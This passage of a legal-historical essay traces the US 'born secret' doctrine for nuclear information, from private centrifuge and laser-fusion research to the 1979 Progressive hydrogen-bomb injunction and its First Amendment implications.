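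Paul McCloskey, a Republican congressman who had been a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, added his own views to the report. He wrote that Justice Department and FBI witnesses saw little hope of convicting private citizens under the Act, and that he agreed.

### Before the Secretary signs

Under section 1045.90 of the regulation, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must personally make any decision to classify private work and record it in writing. The Department must then publish a notice in the Federal Register. The notice may leave out every detail of the decision, and must protect both national security and the interests of the private party. The public can learn from the notice that the Department has used the power, but another inventor may not be able to tell whether the decision covers similar work.

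It is unclear whether private work is secret before the Secretary signs. Neither the Act's definition nor the regulation's presumption of secrecy makes an exception for it. Under section 1045.45, the Secretary determines whether private information "is classified", which also suggests that the signature only confirms an existing status. Under section 1045.90, however, the Department "may classify" such information, a power it would probably not need if the information were already classified.

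The answer matters to anyone who publishes before a decision. If private work is secret at birth, its author may have disclosed Restricted Data by publishing it. If it becomes secret only when an official signs the decision, the author disclosed no Restricted Data, and a later decision should not make the earlier publication a crime. The rule for private work would then be close to ordinary classification, except that a cabinet officer or a deputy would have to make the decision.

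A court would probably give more weight to the Act than to the regulation, and this favours the view that information is secret from the moment it is created. But the Department wrote the special procedure itself, and a defendant could reasonably ask what purpose it served if the information was already secret.

Doubt about whether the Act covers people outside government is almost as old as the Act. In July 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark wrote to the Commission about "censorship of 'off-project' development", meaning control of atomic work outside the government's programme. He saw "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover such work, but he admitted there were difficulties and suggested adding "whatever the source or origin" to the Act. The Commission forwarded his letter to the congressional committee on atomic energy, which took no action.

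Through the 1950s, the Commission avoided the problem because its contracts and access permits bound companies to its secrecy rules. Critics wanted more than access, and in 1953 Oscar Ruebhausen, who chaired a New York lawyers' committee on atomic energy, proposed that most atomic data be "born free", except for categories such as weapons. In 1957 Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told Congress that outsiders "dare not publish an original thought" because only a few officials knew which information was open.

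### *Scientific American*, 1950

The best-known early clash with a publisher came in 1950, when *Scientific American* was printing an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. The Commission objected to several passages. The publisher, Gerard Piel, agreed to remove them, though he protested that the material was already public. The magazine destroyed about 3,000 finished copies and printed a shortened version. The dispute never went to court.

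Bethe had known government secrets for years, so the episode is weak evidence of how the rule applied to outsiders. Piel, however, was a private publisher, and he complied with the Commission's demands without an injunction.

### Private centrifuges and a regulation that never took effect

In 1960 several American companies wanted to develop gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. European firms had done much of the recent research, and the Commission did not want to put American industry at a disadvantage. It also feared that centrifuge plants might be cheap and easy to hide, and so help more countries get the bomb.

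The Commission first offered companies a permit to see its centrifuge data if they agreed to share their technical results and license their inventions to the government for a royalty. The staff noticed that a company that didn't want the data would have neither obligation. In April 1961 the Commission therefore extended the permit rules, Part 25 of its regulations, to private centrifuge work "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired". The Commission never mentioned born secrecy, but Hewlett argues that the change made sense only if private research would itself produce Restricted Data.

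By 1963 the staff was uneasy again. A few companies had contracts abroad, and some were developing commercial devices that could also help make weapons material. The staff proposed a new regulation, Part 26, which would require a permit to share privately generated Restricted Data. The 1964 draft stated openly, for the first time, that the Act covered information from people with no past role in government atomic work. The staff had also considered banning all private exchange of centrifuge data, but rejected the idea because a ban would have raised "in the sharpest focus" the question of whether the government was taking people's property without compensation.

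Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, doubted in 1965 that the Act gave the Commission authority over private data. He argued that such control would have been a drastic step, and that Congress would have mentioned it when explaining the Act's other controls. One provision required contractors and licensees to promise to protect Restricted Data, which implied that the Commission could not require this of other people. Another allowed the Commission to protect data that a person received through an activity authorised under the Act, which would not seem to cover an inventor working alone.

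Franklin Parks, the Commission's lawyer on the subject, admitted that these arguments had "substantial merit" but replied that Barrett had ignored the fears of 1946, when protecting the secret of the bomb was a top concern. Hewlett judges that Parks put the regulation in a more favourable historical context without strictly refuting Barrett. The Justice Department accepted the draft in 1966 on condition that the Commission delete its references to criminal penalties, which the Commission replaced with a reference to injunctions.

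When the Commission published its proposal in 1967, the New York City Bar Association called the broad definition "indeed fragile support" for such a limit on private rights and considered the regulation unconstitutional. The American Civil Liberties Union objected to the regulation as a prior restraint.

The hearings on the Act included at least one mention of private data, although the bar association claimed there was none. In 1946 Secretary of War Robert Patterson told senators that the Espionage Act did not cover military information "discovered or developed by private persons". The senators had therefore heard of the gap, but his remark doesn't prove that they meant to fill it.

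Critics had called the rule vague, so the Commission's lawyers then tried narrower definitions, but their colleagues complained that these left loopholes. The lawyers also considered "no-fund contracts", under which a company would accept secrecy rules and the Commission would pay it nothing. Supporters thought a contract would avoid the argument about the Commission's legal authority. The General Counsel called it "very unorthodox" to require private people to enter a contract, since governments normally direct people rather than negotiate with them. He also worried that without common standards the Commission might treat companies unequally.

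The commissioners reviewed another draft in January 1969, remained unconvinced, and sent the legal questions to outside lawyers. Part 26 never took effect.

### KMS Fusion

Late in 1969 KMS Industries, a Michigan research company, consulted the Commission about its work on laser fusion, in which it hoped to start a fusion reaction by heating small pellets of fuel with lasers. Because the research might also help in designing hydrogen bombs, a private company was again producing information that the Commission considered born secret. Without Part 26, the Commission went back to negotiating no-fund contracts, the method its lawyers had criticised two years earlier.

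Keith Brueckner, a physicist at KMS Fusion, applied for a patent on fuel pellets in July 1970. The government treated the application as Restricted Data from the start and added a secrecy order in October, which lasted until 1974. Although the application was by then unclassified, the Patent Office refused the patent because it considered the invention useful only in an atomic weapon, and the Act allows no patents on such inventions. A federal appeals court reversed the decision in June 1980, with the Energy Department supporting Brueckner.

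### Two students

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate supervised by the physicist Freeman Dyson, used public sources to write a physics paper on the design of an atomic bomb. The paper made him briefly famous, and nobody prosecuted him. It is doubtful that the government classified the paper, though popular accounts often say it did. McCloskey's 1980 account of private people and government scientists whose writings the Energy Department had classified does not include Phillips. McCloskey did not offer a complete list, however, so the omission isn't proof.

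The evidence about Dmitri Rotow, a Harvard student, is firmer. In May 1978 he found a weapons document in the public library at Los Alamos and wrote a paper about it. The Energy Department then classified the paper. The next year he returned, this time for the American Civil Liberties Union, to see what else was publicly available, and copied another document. A librarian who saw him working discovered that officials had declassified it by mistake. Some Department officials apparently believed that Rotow, among others, must have relied on a leak, although he had used a public library.

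### SILEX and other private inventions

In 2001, the Energy Department classified private information about SILEX, the Australian company Silex Systems' laser process for enriching uranium. The company continued to develop the process commercially under secrecy rules.

Secrecy News described SILEX as the only case in which the government had classified privately generated information, but later corrected this. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who directed the Department's Office of Classification, knew of at least one other case, involving a different laser method of separating isotopes. Bryan Siebert, a former director, recalled that long before SILEX, officials had considered some KMS Fusion technology classified. Both men spoke from memory, so there may be more cases.

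Weston-Dawkes also described a long history of officials approaching private researchers whose work might need review. In 1972 the Commission published a notice telling "any person" who demonstrated a way of separating isotopes to contact it for guidance on classification. Inventors often could not know whether their work was secret before they were supposed to report it.

Secrecy News points out that disputes over articles usually concern information the government already holds and has classified. Officials can compare a magazine's article about a bomb with their own files. But when someone outside government invents something new, officials must decide whether to restrict an idea the government may never have had.

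### Patents, contracts and threats

Patent records suggest that the rule reached private work beyond these few cases. In 1980 the Energy Department was sponsoring secrecy orders on 76 privately owned patent applications, all of which it judged to contain Restricted Data. Orders on private applications lasted 11 years on average. Some of the owners may have had government contracts or access to official data, so the applications did not necessarily all come from independent work. Still, the government used the power against private property fairly regularly, mostly out of public view.

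Inventors had little chance of avoiding the rule. Anyone who invented something useful for producing nuclear material or atomic energy had to apply for a patent or report the invention to the Department within six months. An application could lead to a secrecy order, and a report could lead officials to decide that the invention contained Restricted Data. Compensation was possible but rare. By 1980, the board that heard claims under the Act had considered 40, only two of which involved secrecy orders. The board rejected one of those two, and the inventor in the other case settled for $120,000 and gave the government all rights to the invention.

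The Department had less control over people who wanted only to publish. At a hearing in March 1980, McCloskey asked its deputy general counsel, Eric Fygi, whether the threat of using the law was a more important weapon than the law itself. Fygi said that this "may very well be true", though he denied that officials were deliberately frightening scientists into silence. McCloskey thought the uncertainty itself was silencing them, particularly government scientists, who could break the law without intending or expecting any harm. Congressman Wilson, the senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, complained, by contrast, that the FBI and the Justice Department were reluctant to prosecute.

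Contracts, permits and patents gave officials leverage over people who needed something from the government, such as data, money or legal protection for an invention. Piel needed none of these in 1950 but complied anyway. If a publisher refused, the government had to either let the article appear or ask a judge to stop it.

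## Stopping a publication in court: the Progressive case of 1979

In March 1979 *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000, told the Energy Department that it would print an article on the hydrogen bomb unless a court stopped it. A federal judge blocked publication, and the article came out six months late. The lawsuit is the fullest test of the born-secret rule in an American court, but it ended before any appeals court ruled.

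### From lecture prop to restraining order

Howard Morland, the author, was a freelance writer who had taken a few undergraduate science courses and served in the air force during the Vietnam War. Morland (1999) recalls in *The Holocaust Bomb* that he first wanted a picture and a model of a hydrogen bomb for his anti-nuclear lectures, with each part carrying the logo of the company that made it. He had already started when he found out that the information was secret. He learned from a book by a former weapons-laboratory director that the central idea behind the bomb was still not public. He then collected encyclopaedia articles about it, including one by Edward Teller and one by Hans Bethe, who had both worked on the original design, and noticed that the explanations differed.

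In 1978 *The Progressive*'s editor, Erwin Knoll, and its managing editor, Samuel Day, asked Morland to write about government secrecy. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), written by four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory who reviewed Morland's draft and later helped the defence, describes what followed. Morland spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants on tours the Energy Department arranged, and asking people who knew more than he did whether his diagrams were right. At a talk in a University of Alabama dormitory, he asked about 30 undergraduates how the bomb worked, and one gave a partly correct answer. He wrote that weapons workers enjoy talking shop and learn to do it without using classified words.

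In February 1979 Day sent drafts out for review. A graduate student passed his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who urged the editors not to print the article. When they refused, Rathjens gave the draft to the Energy Department. The editors also sent the Department a copy, with a letter asking it to verify the technical details. The copy arrived on 27 February, according to the judge's findings in Warren (1979), *United States v. Progressive, Inc*.

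On 1 March the Department's general counsel told the editors that the article contained Restricted Data. The next day Duane Sewell, the assistant secretary in charge of weapons programmes, offered to help them rewrite the secret parts. The government wanted to remove about a fifth of the text. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish everything unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order.

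The government sued the following day. The local judge disqualified himself, so the case went to Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee. On 9 March he issued a temporary restraining order, remarking that he would "think a long hard time" before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then the dictator of Uganda. Morland says Warren had not yet read the article. On 10 March the Energy Secretary, James Schlesinger, telephoned editors at four large newspapers, partly to stop anyone else from printing the article first.

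The next step was a hearing on a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until the court decides the case. Warren moved the hearing from 16 to 26 March so that both sides could prepare. Accounts date his ruling to either 26 or 28 March. He issued the injunction and his main opinion on the 26th, then signed the formal findings of fact and conclusions of law on the 28th.

### What the experts swore to

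Both sides made their case in written statements, and nobody cross-examined the witnesses. The American Civil Liberties Union proposed that the court appoint independent scientists to assess how dangerous the article was. The government objected that the dispute was "not factual but judgmental", and Judge Warren thought a panel would only add more expert opinions. He sealed the sensitive filings, and the government opposed letting the defendants see its secret submissions.

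Bethe's affidavit impressed Warren most. Bethe had written the 1950 *Scientific American* article that officials censored, and the defence had used it as a source. He swore that sizeable parts of Morland's text were Restricted Data and that its main concepts did not appear in the public literature. He doubted that scientists outside government weapons programmes knew them, and believed that publication would "substantially hasten" the development of hydrogen bombs elsewhere. Jack Rosengren, a weapons physicist who advised the government, swore that no public source correctly described the type of design used in American weapons. DeVolpi and colleagues point out that Warren's finding on this question closely follows Rosengren's wording.

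Theodore Postol, one of the four Argonne physicists, was the main scientific witness for the defence. Postol, who had never worked on weapons, swore that any competent physicist could reach Morland's conclusions from the diagram in Teller's encyclopaedia article, "not within years, but within hours". Seven other physicists, some of whom had worked on the Manhattan Project or at the weapons laboratories, supported him in nearly identical statements. Ray Kidder, a senior weapons physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, called Rosengren's affidavit misleading and partly wrong.

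Postol's estimate of hours is hard to accept at face value. He and his three colleagues admit in their book that the draft contained ideas that had not occurred to them, although none of them had tried to work the problem out. An idea looks much easier to derive once someone has stated it. Kosta Tsipis, another physicist who opposed the government's position, conceded that the article could shorten another country's work on a bomb, though he thought it contained far too little information to build one. The government quoted this concession in a classified brief.

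In an exchange of letters with Bethe that May, Kidder wrote that a foreign study group could not miss the secret if it compared certain public articles. Bethe replied that their disagreement depended on whether the articles "are considered independently, or collected together". A government that had already decided to build a hydrogen bomb would surely search the literature and collect them, so Kidder has the better argument about the countries that mattered most. Bethe's argument is stronger for a country with only a passing interest. He also thought that foreign scientists would pay more attention to a serious magazine than to a daily newspaper.

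In a secret affidavit, Rosengren and a colleague, William Grayson, claimed that Morland must have had "a great deal of guidance" from someone with access to secret designs. The defence could not answer this in public. DeVolpi and colleagues later examined the government's analysis and found no justification for the charge, and the government never prosecuted anyone. The government did not legally need to prove the charge, because its theory did not depend on a leak, as the press lawyer Goodale (1979) wrote in *'Born Classified'* three days before the hearing.

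### Warren's argument

Warren accepted that some of the material was already public, but he thought a writer could still create something secret from it by recognising which facts were relevant, asking the right questions and guessing correctly. His example was the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. The example shows that someone can work out hidden information from an open source, but also that a good scientist may be able to do so without a journalist's help.

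Warren then asked whether the article was a "do-it yourself" guide to the bomb and answered "Probably not", since a country would also need a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it might help "a medium size nation" work faster by avoiding "blind alleys". He recalled that in the late 1930s a French team had overlooked an elementary point about chain reactions, and that for about a year no other physicist noticed. He added that only five countries had hydrogen bombs, some 26 years after the first American explosion. He wrote that other countries would perhaps get them eventually, but that with weapons of mass annihilation even a delay could matter.

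Judge Warren could find "no plausible reason" why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. The defendants replied on appeal that a judge may not decide what the press needs to print. Even DeVolpi and colleagues had felt, when they reviewed the draft, that Morland could criticise secrecy with far less detail. Morland answered that he wanted to show that the supposed secret was easy to find, and could hardly do that without giving it. This is a fair reply for the article's argument about secrecy, but it doesn't explain why the details were needed to discuss budgets, arms control or safety at the weapons plants.

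The magazine relied heavily on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had refused to stop two newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case on three grounds: the history dealt with events at least three years old, the government had shown little danger from it beyond embarrassment, and the Progressive case involved "a specific statute", section 2274 of the Atomic Energy Act. He read the section's ban on communicating Restricted Data as covering publication in a magazine. But he also held that the likely harm would have justified an injunction even without a statute, so the third ground is less important than it first appears.

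The defendants still had to have the state of mind that section 2274 requires. The government argued in its complaint that they had reason to expect harm because officials had warned them. If a warning is enough, the government can satisfy this part of the offence by issuing one. Knoll swore that he expected publication to benefit the country. Warren found that the defendants had reason to believe publication would cause harm, but he didn't say whether the warnings had persuaded him.

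The findings also become more certain as they go on. Two of them state that the article "could" help certain countries get the bomb sooner. A later one states that publication "will result in" direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the United States, although no further evidence appears in between. Warren wrote in his opinion that an injunction would restrict the defendants' rights in "a drastic and substantial fashion", but the findings state that it would not substantially harm them.

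Before issuing the injunction, the judge offered the parties mediation, which the Federation of American Scientists had suggested. Five mediators, including two weapons scientists and two media representatives, would have ten days to negotiate the deletions. If they failed, he would issue the injunction. The magazine declined. As DeVolpi and colleagues point out, these terms gave the government little reason to compromise.

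### The unequal harms, with numbers

Warren based his decision mainly on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could reverse that mistake. If he wrongly allowed publication, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could undo.

The argument can be written as an inequality. Let *p* be the added probability of catastrophe, meaning the probability if the magazine publishes minus the probability if it doesn't. Let *L* be the cost of the catastrophe and *C* the cost to free speech of an injunction. On a simple comparison of expected costs, the judge should restrain publication if

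*p* × *L* > *C*

or, equivalently, if *p* is greater than *C* divided by *L*. The numbers below are invented, and *C* is always 1.

| Added probability *p* | Loss *L* | Expected loss *p* × *L* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | 10 | Restrain |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 million | 0.01 | Publish |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 trillion | 10,000 | Restrain |

With a loss of 1 million, the judge should restrain the article if it adds more than one chance in a million of catastrophe. The first two rows differ only in the added probability, which the scientists disputed. The second and last rows have the same added probability, and their results differ only because the assumed loss is larger in the last row.

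If the loss has no upper limit, any added probability of it, however small, justifies restraint. The same reasoning would justify suppressing Teller's encyclopaedia article and most physics textbooks, since each might help a bomb programme slightly. The government claimed in its brief that publication would bring civilisation "one step closer to its potential destruction". This asserts that publication would add some risk but doesn't estimate how much.

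An unlimited loss can also be a reason against secrecy. DeVolpi and colleagues argued that excessive secrecy might make nuclear war more likely by keeping the public out of decisions about weapons. If they were right, *p* would be negative, and an unlimited loss would require publication whatever other harm it did. The decision would then depend only on whether *p*, a tiny number that nobody can measure, was above or below zero.

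A judge would do better to put a finite value on the loss and ask how publication could lead to it. DeVolpi and colleagues set out the steps that Warren's argument required, and the probabilities assigned to them here are again invented. Suppose there is 1 chance in 10 that a country learns something from the article that it would not have found elsewhere, 1 in 10 that it starts or speeds up a programme as a result, 1 in 10 that the programme succeeds, 1 in 2 that other countries fail to stop it, and 1 in 100 that its bomb leads to a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. Multiplying these gives an added probability of 5 in a million, five times the threshold in the first example, so the judge should block publication. But if the same material is available in a library, the first probability might be only 1 in 100. The added probability of war would then be 1 in 2 million, which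 is below the threshold, and the judge should allow publication.

The harm to speech can also vary, because an injunction affects more than one article if it makes the next injunction easier to get. If *C* is 100 instead of 1, the threshold in the first example rises to 1 in 10,000.

The risk of an irreversible mistake is still a good reason to wait while a court finds out more, and it supports the restraining order of 9 March quite well. Two days after the order, the *New York Times* called a week or two of delay for a monthly magazine "a tolerable price", though within a fortnight it had turned against the government's case. The argument supports an open-ended injunction less well, particularly from a judge who had declined the independent advice that might have narrowed the range of *p*.

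### Secrets on the library shelves

While preparing the appeal, the defence obtained much stronger evidence that the material was public. Dmitri Rotow, the former Harvard student who was searching the Los Alamos public library for the American Civil Liberties Union, had taken less than half an hour to find a secret 1956 report on weapons tests. Officials had declassified it by mistake, and it had been on the open shelves for more than four years. The library had also held a similar report from 1958. On 11 June both sides agreed in writing that the 1958 report gave all three concepts that the government called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb.

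The 1956 report was also more sensitive than Morland's article. Gerald Marsh, another of the Argonne physicists, swore that the report contained everything accurate in the article and went far beyond it. Alexander DeVolpi, a third, noted that foreign scientists attending meetings in the building could have walked into the library and copied either report.

The defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction, and he heard them in a closed hearing on 12 June. He refused three days later, in Warren (1979), *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. He issued only a short public order and kept his reasons secret. Even the defendants could not read the opinion, according to Parker's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case.

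Warren held that the library reports were not in the public domain, because officials had released them by mistake and withdrawn them as soon as they discovered the error. He called it "a matter of conjecture" whether foreign agents had seen them. He then considered recent articles in the *Milwaukee Sentinel* and *Fusion* magazine. In March he had found that two of the three concepts were possibly public already and the third was not. The *Sentinel* had since touched on the third, but Warren thought its account was too vague and speculative to make the concept public. He concluded that only Morland had described all three accurately and in detail.

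Each step in Warren's reasoning is defensible, but together the steps left the defendants almost no way to win. Warren relied on an earlier ruling that classified information becomes public only through official disclosure. The newspaper articles failed that test because they were unofficial, and the library reports failed it because they had been officially released by mistake. Only a deliberate declassification was certain to pass. Warren also counted his uncertainty about the library against the magazine, although a government seeking to stop publication in advance is supposed to carry the burden of proof.

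The June evidence affects the estimate of how much publication would have added to the probability of catastrophe. The library at Los Alamos had far fewer visitors than the magazine had readers, so the government could still claim that the injunction limited the spread of the information. But a foreign intelligence service was the kind of reader that might have visited the library.

### How the lawsuit confirmed the secret

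Morland's article was limited as a guide to American weapons because nobody outside the government could tell whether he was right. The Argonne physicists found serious technical errors in the draft and could not judge how closely his diagrams matched a real warhead. The government then largely answered that question by suing. In a sealed memorandum quoted by DeVolpi and colleagues, it admitted that the lawsuit itself confirmed that the information was "essentially correct".

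From the start, officials and weapons scientists confirmed in public affidavits that the article was accurate and sensitive. The government's sealed affidavits revealed more, because Rosengren and Grayson corrected Morland's mistakes to explain how hard the design was to infer. The censors also deleted page references from one of Postol's affidavits but left the same list of references, with page numbers, attached to another, so anyone who compared the two could see which pages worried the government.

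The Energy Department has a rule against commenting on suspected secrets to prevent this kind of confirmation, but the government can hardly ask a judge to suppress an article without saying why it matters. The government could have said less in public and relied more on sealed evidence, but the defendants would then have had even less chance to answer.

The four physicists complained about the open affidavits in a letter to Senator John Glenn, who chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation. Glenn's committee sent the letter to the Energy Department for comment, and the Department classified it. A Berkeley student newspaper, the *Daily Californian*, printed it in defiance of a government order. According to Parker, seven newspapers eventually published the letter.

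The case also made it harder to contain the Los Alamos report. The Department never asked Rotow whom he had given copies to. Glenn later explained that someone had feared trying to recover the copies would prejudice the lawsuit.

### Hansen's letter

The appeals court in Chicago and the Supreme Court both refused to speed up the appeal. In its August brief, the government added the argument that the First Amendment protects technical data about weapons no more than it protects obscenity. This alarmed newspapers that had hesitated to support the magazine, and the *Chicago Tribune* pointed out that many of the dangers facing the public involve technical disputes. Three judges heard the appeal in mid-September.

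By then Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California, had also tried to show that the secret was public. He had run a contest in which people designed hydrogen bombs from open sources, and he submitted their entries to the Energy Department. The first design that the Department classified would win. Hansen had not seen Morland's article, but he put together a description from his reading and the material that people sent him. He included it in a letter to Senator Charles Percy, in which he also asked why the government had not prosecuted several prominent insiders who, he claimed, had revealed secrets.

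The Department classified this letter too and obtained a court order against the *Daily Californian*. The *Chicago Tribune* told the government it intended to print parts of the letter. On 16 September the *Madison Press Connection*, a newspaper in the magazine's home city, printed it first. The next day the government announced it was dropping its case against *The Progressive*, because the letter had made the information public. The magazine printed Morland's article in full in its November issue.

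An injunction binds only the people it names and those who act with them, so the government would have needed a new order for every newspaper that obtained the letter. After the letter appeared in print in Madison, restraining *The Progressive* would have prevented very little but cost the magazine as much as before. The magazine had already spent about a quarter of a million dollars and lost subscribers, and Warren refused to make the government reimburse it.

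### What the participants thought afterwards

Sewell told a House subcommittee that the government had been "forced" to give up once the Hansen letter was widely available. The Justice Department opened a criminal inquiry into both disclosures, then announced in September 1980 that it would not prosecute anyone. Hugh DeWitt, a Livermore physicist who had given evidence for the magazine, received a reprimand for minor breaches of security rules while preparing his statement. The laboratory's director also asked for the matter to be referred to the FBI, which found no basis for action. The laboratory withdrew the reprimand in October 1980.

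Few people defended everything the magazine did. Floyd Abrams, a prominent First Amendment lawyer, told Congress that he saw no persuasive editorial reason to publish the article, but that the country was "well served" by the government's defeat. Melvin Price, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, still thought the law should restrict publication of weapon designs.

DeVolpi and colleagues would not have chosen Morland's subject either, and they did not want to abolish nuclear secrecy. They proposed to separate information that outsiders can deduce from information that requires expensive experiments, such as measurements from weapons tests. They thought secrecy could protect the experimental information but that trying to restrain the rest was futile. The distinction is useful, but experts may disagree about what is deducible. Postol spoke of hours, while Bethe spoke of "extensive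 analysis and creativity".

Morland concluded that later events had proved the government's witnesses wrong about the danger. He also reports that Freeman Dyson, the physicist who had supervised the Princeton student's bomb paper, changed his mind. Dyson first told him that millions of people would suffer because of the article. But in a 1984 book, Dyson argued that it had done some good, because a weapon without mysteries would no longer attract first-rate scientists. His guess about what motivates scientists is plausible, but he could not show that the article had affected anyone's career.

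### What the dismissal left undecided

Once the information was public, the case was moot, meaning there was no live dispute left to settle. The record of the appeal, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), says only that the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed it on 1 October. The appeals court never decided whether Restricted Data includes private people's original work, whether the Act allows an injunction when harm is merely possible, or whether an official warning can give an author reason to expect harm. It also did not rule on the government's claim that technical data falls outside the First Amendment.

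The parties then spent months negotiating over the sealed files. They released some documents in full and others with deletions. For a third group, which was not classified, they agreed that certain passages could be released only if nobody named the government as their source. DeVolpi and colleagues later gave a copy of the released file to the University of Chicago Libraries, so readers can now check much of the evidence that the defendants could not discuss in 1979.

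Warren's opinions still stand, and Parker writes that they provide precedent for later decisions on classification. But a trial judge's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts, and a legal commentator whom DeVolpi and colleagues quote thought the reasoning would probably have failed on appeal. DeVolpi and colleagues suspect that the Justice Department feared the same result, since a ruling that the Act was unconstitutional could have damaged the whole system of nuclear secrecy. By withdrawing, the government avoided that risk and kept its interpretation of the Act. The magazine published its article but lost the chance to challenge the law in a higher court.

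## Fitting the rule to the First Amendment: articles, code and weights

The *Progressive* case did not settle whether the born-secret rule is constitutional, so anyone judging the rule has to apply the general First Amendment tests. The government needs a stronger reason to stop an article in advance than to prosecute its author afterwards, and its case is easiest against people who signed a promise to keep quiet. Software is harder to judge because a program can both explain an idea to a reader and make a machine carry it out.

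### Sailing dates and bomb designs

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. Officials had used the law against a Minneapolis weekly that accused them of tolerating gangsters. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the main purpose of press freedom was to prevent such restraints on publication. He left a narrow exception that allowed the government, in wartime, to stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or the location of troops.

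The Court considered that exception again in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. Its unsigned opinion held only that the government had not justified a restraint. The standard lawyers now quote comes from Justice Potter Stewart's concurrence, which only Justice Byron White joined. Stewart could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Justice William Brennan, in his own opinion, would have required proof that publication would inevitably cause harm comparable to endangering a ship already at sea.

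A working hydrogen bomb design fits this exception about as well as any text could. Publishing it would do irreparable damage, but not immediately or directly, because a foreign government would still have to build the bomb. The government's best reply is that immediacy matters for a troopship because a judge who waits will be too late, and that the last chance to act on a weapon design is just before publication. This is a sensible account of the exception's purpose, but it would apply to almost any idea that seems dangerous, including many that turn out to be harmless.

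Stewart's test also conflicts with Judge Warren's 1979 argument from unequal harms. The test requires that the damage be sure to follow, so a small chance of catastrophe is never enough to block publication, however large the loss. This prevents the government from winning simply by describing a worse disaster, but a judge who took "surely" literally could hardly ever stop the publication of a weapon design.

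The Atomic Energy Act expressly allows injunctions, and the government had no such statute to rely on in 1971. Stewart noted, though, that courts would still have to decide whether such a statute was constitutional. Goodale doubts that the Act covers the press. The offence is to "communicate, transmit, or disclose" Restricted Data, and the wording does not mention publishing. The Espionage Act has similar wording, and the trial judge in the *New York Times* case held that Congress had deliberately left publication out of the relevant section. In ordinary English a magazine communicates with its readers, so Warren's broader reading was plausible. But a court that wanted to avoid the constitutional question could adopt Goodale's.

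### A rule about a subject

Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. Such a law must serve a compelling government interest and be narrowly tailored, meaning it restricts little more speech than that interest requires. A law that regulates only the time, place or manner of speech faces an easier test, intermediate scrutiny. The definition of Restricted Data singles out a subject, so a court would very probably treat the born-secret rule as restricting speech because of its content.

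Few judges would deny that keeping nuclear weapons from spreading is a compelling interest, so the dispute would be about tailoring. In the government's favour, the criminal offences apply only to people who intend harm or have reason to expect it, and officials have published a long list of subjects that they presume open. The Supreme Court has also said that narrow tailoring need not be perfect. On the other side, the definition begins with "all data" and leaves it to officials to release what is harmless. It covers facts that are easy to work out as well as those that took a national laboratory years to discover. A legislature that wanted a narrow law would probably start with the dangerous facts and add to them.

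Mark and Scher think the best precedent for restricting speech on national-security grounds is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A human-rights organisation wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers, which the United States had designated as terrorist groups, how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The Supreme Court upheld a law barring such training, without requiring proof that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher conclude that a compelling interest can rest on a future and uncertain harm.

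They are right about the kind of harm, but the decision is a weaker guide to publishing. The Court stressed that the law left people free to speak independently on any subject and restricted only speech directed to the groups or coordinated with them. A magazine article on the hydrogen bomb is independent speech, and so is an open-weight model that a company offers to everyone, if it is speech at all.

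A defendant could also attack the rule as vague or overbroad. A law is too vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if officials can enforce it as they please. It is overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech compared with the speech it may properly forbid. The word "concerning" in the definition has no clear limit, which creates both problems. The definition also covers the "utilization" of atomic weapons, which on a literal reading includes plans and arguments about when to use them. In a 2005 article that Mark and Scher quote, Morland objects that under the doctrine, the one public policy that has ever put the nation's survival at risk is exempt from free debate.

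The government has a fairly good answer to the vagueness objection for the criminal offences. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to the Espionage Act because defendants had to intend to harm the country or help a foreign nation, or have reason to believe that either would result. The Court took this to require bad faith. The Atomic Energy Act has much the same wording, and Judge Warren found it neither vague nor overbroad as applied to *The Progressive*. The answer is weaker for the duty to submit writing to the Energy Department before publication, because that duty applies to anyone who writes potentially restricted material, whatever they intend.

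### Prosecutions and promises

The Act's criminal penalties are easier to defend than its injunction section because the presumption against prior restraint does not apply to a prosecution after publication. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice White wrote that he could uphold convictions on facts that would not justify an injunction. In a prosecution, a jury also has to agree that the author broke the law.

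A prosecution still punishes speech because of its content, and the ten-year offence requires only "reason to believe" that someone will use the data to do harm. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threats, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment requires prosecutors to prove at least recklessness, meaning the speaker knew of the risk and went ahead anyway. An author who reveals nuclear facts could claim at least as much protection as someone who sends threats. The government would probably reply that *Gorin* already requires bad faith.

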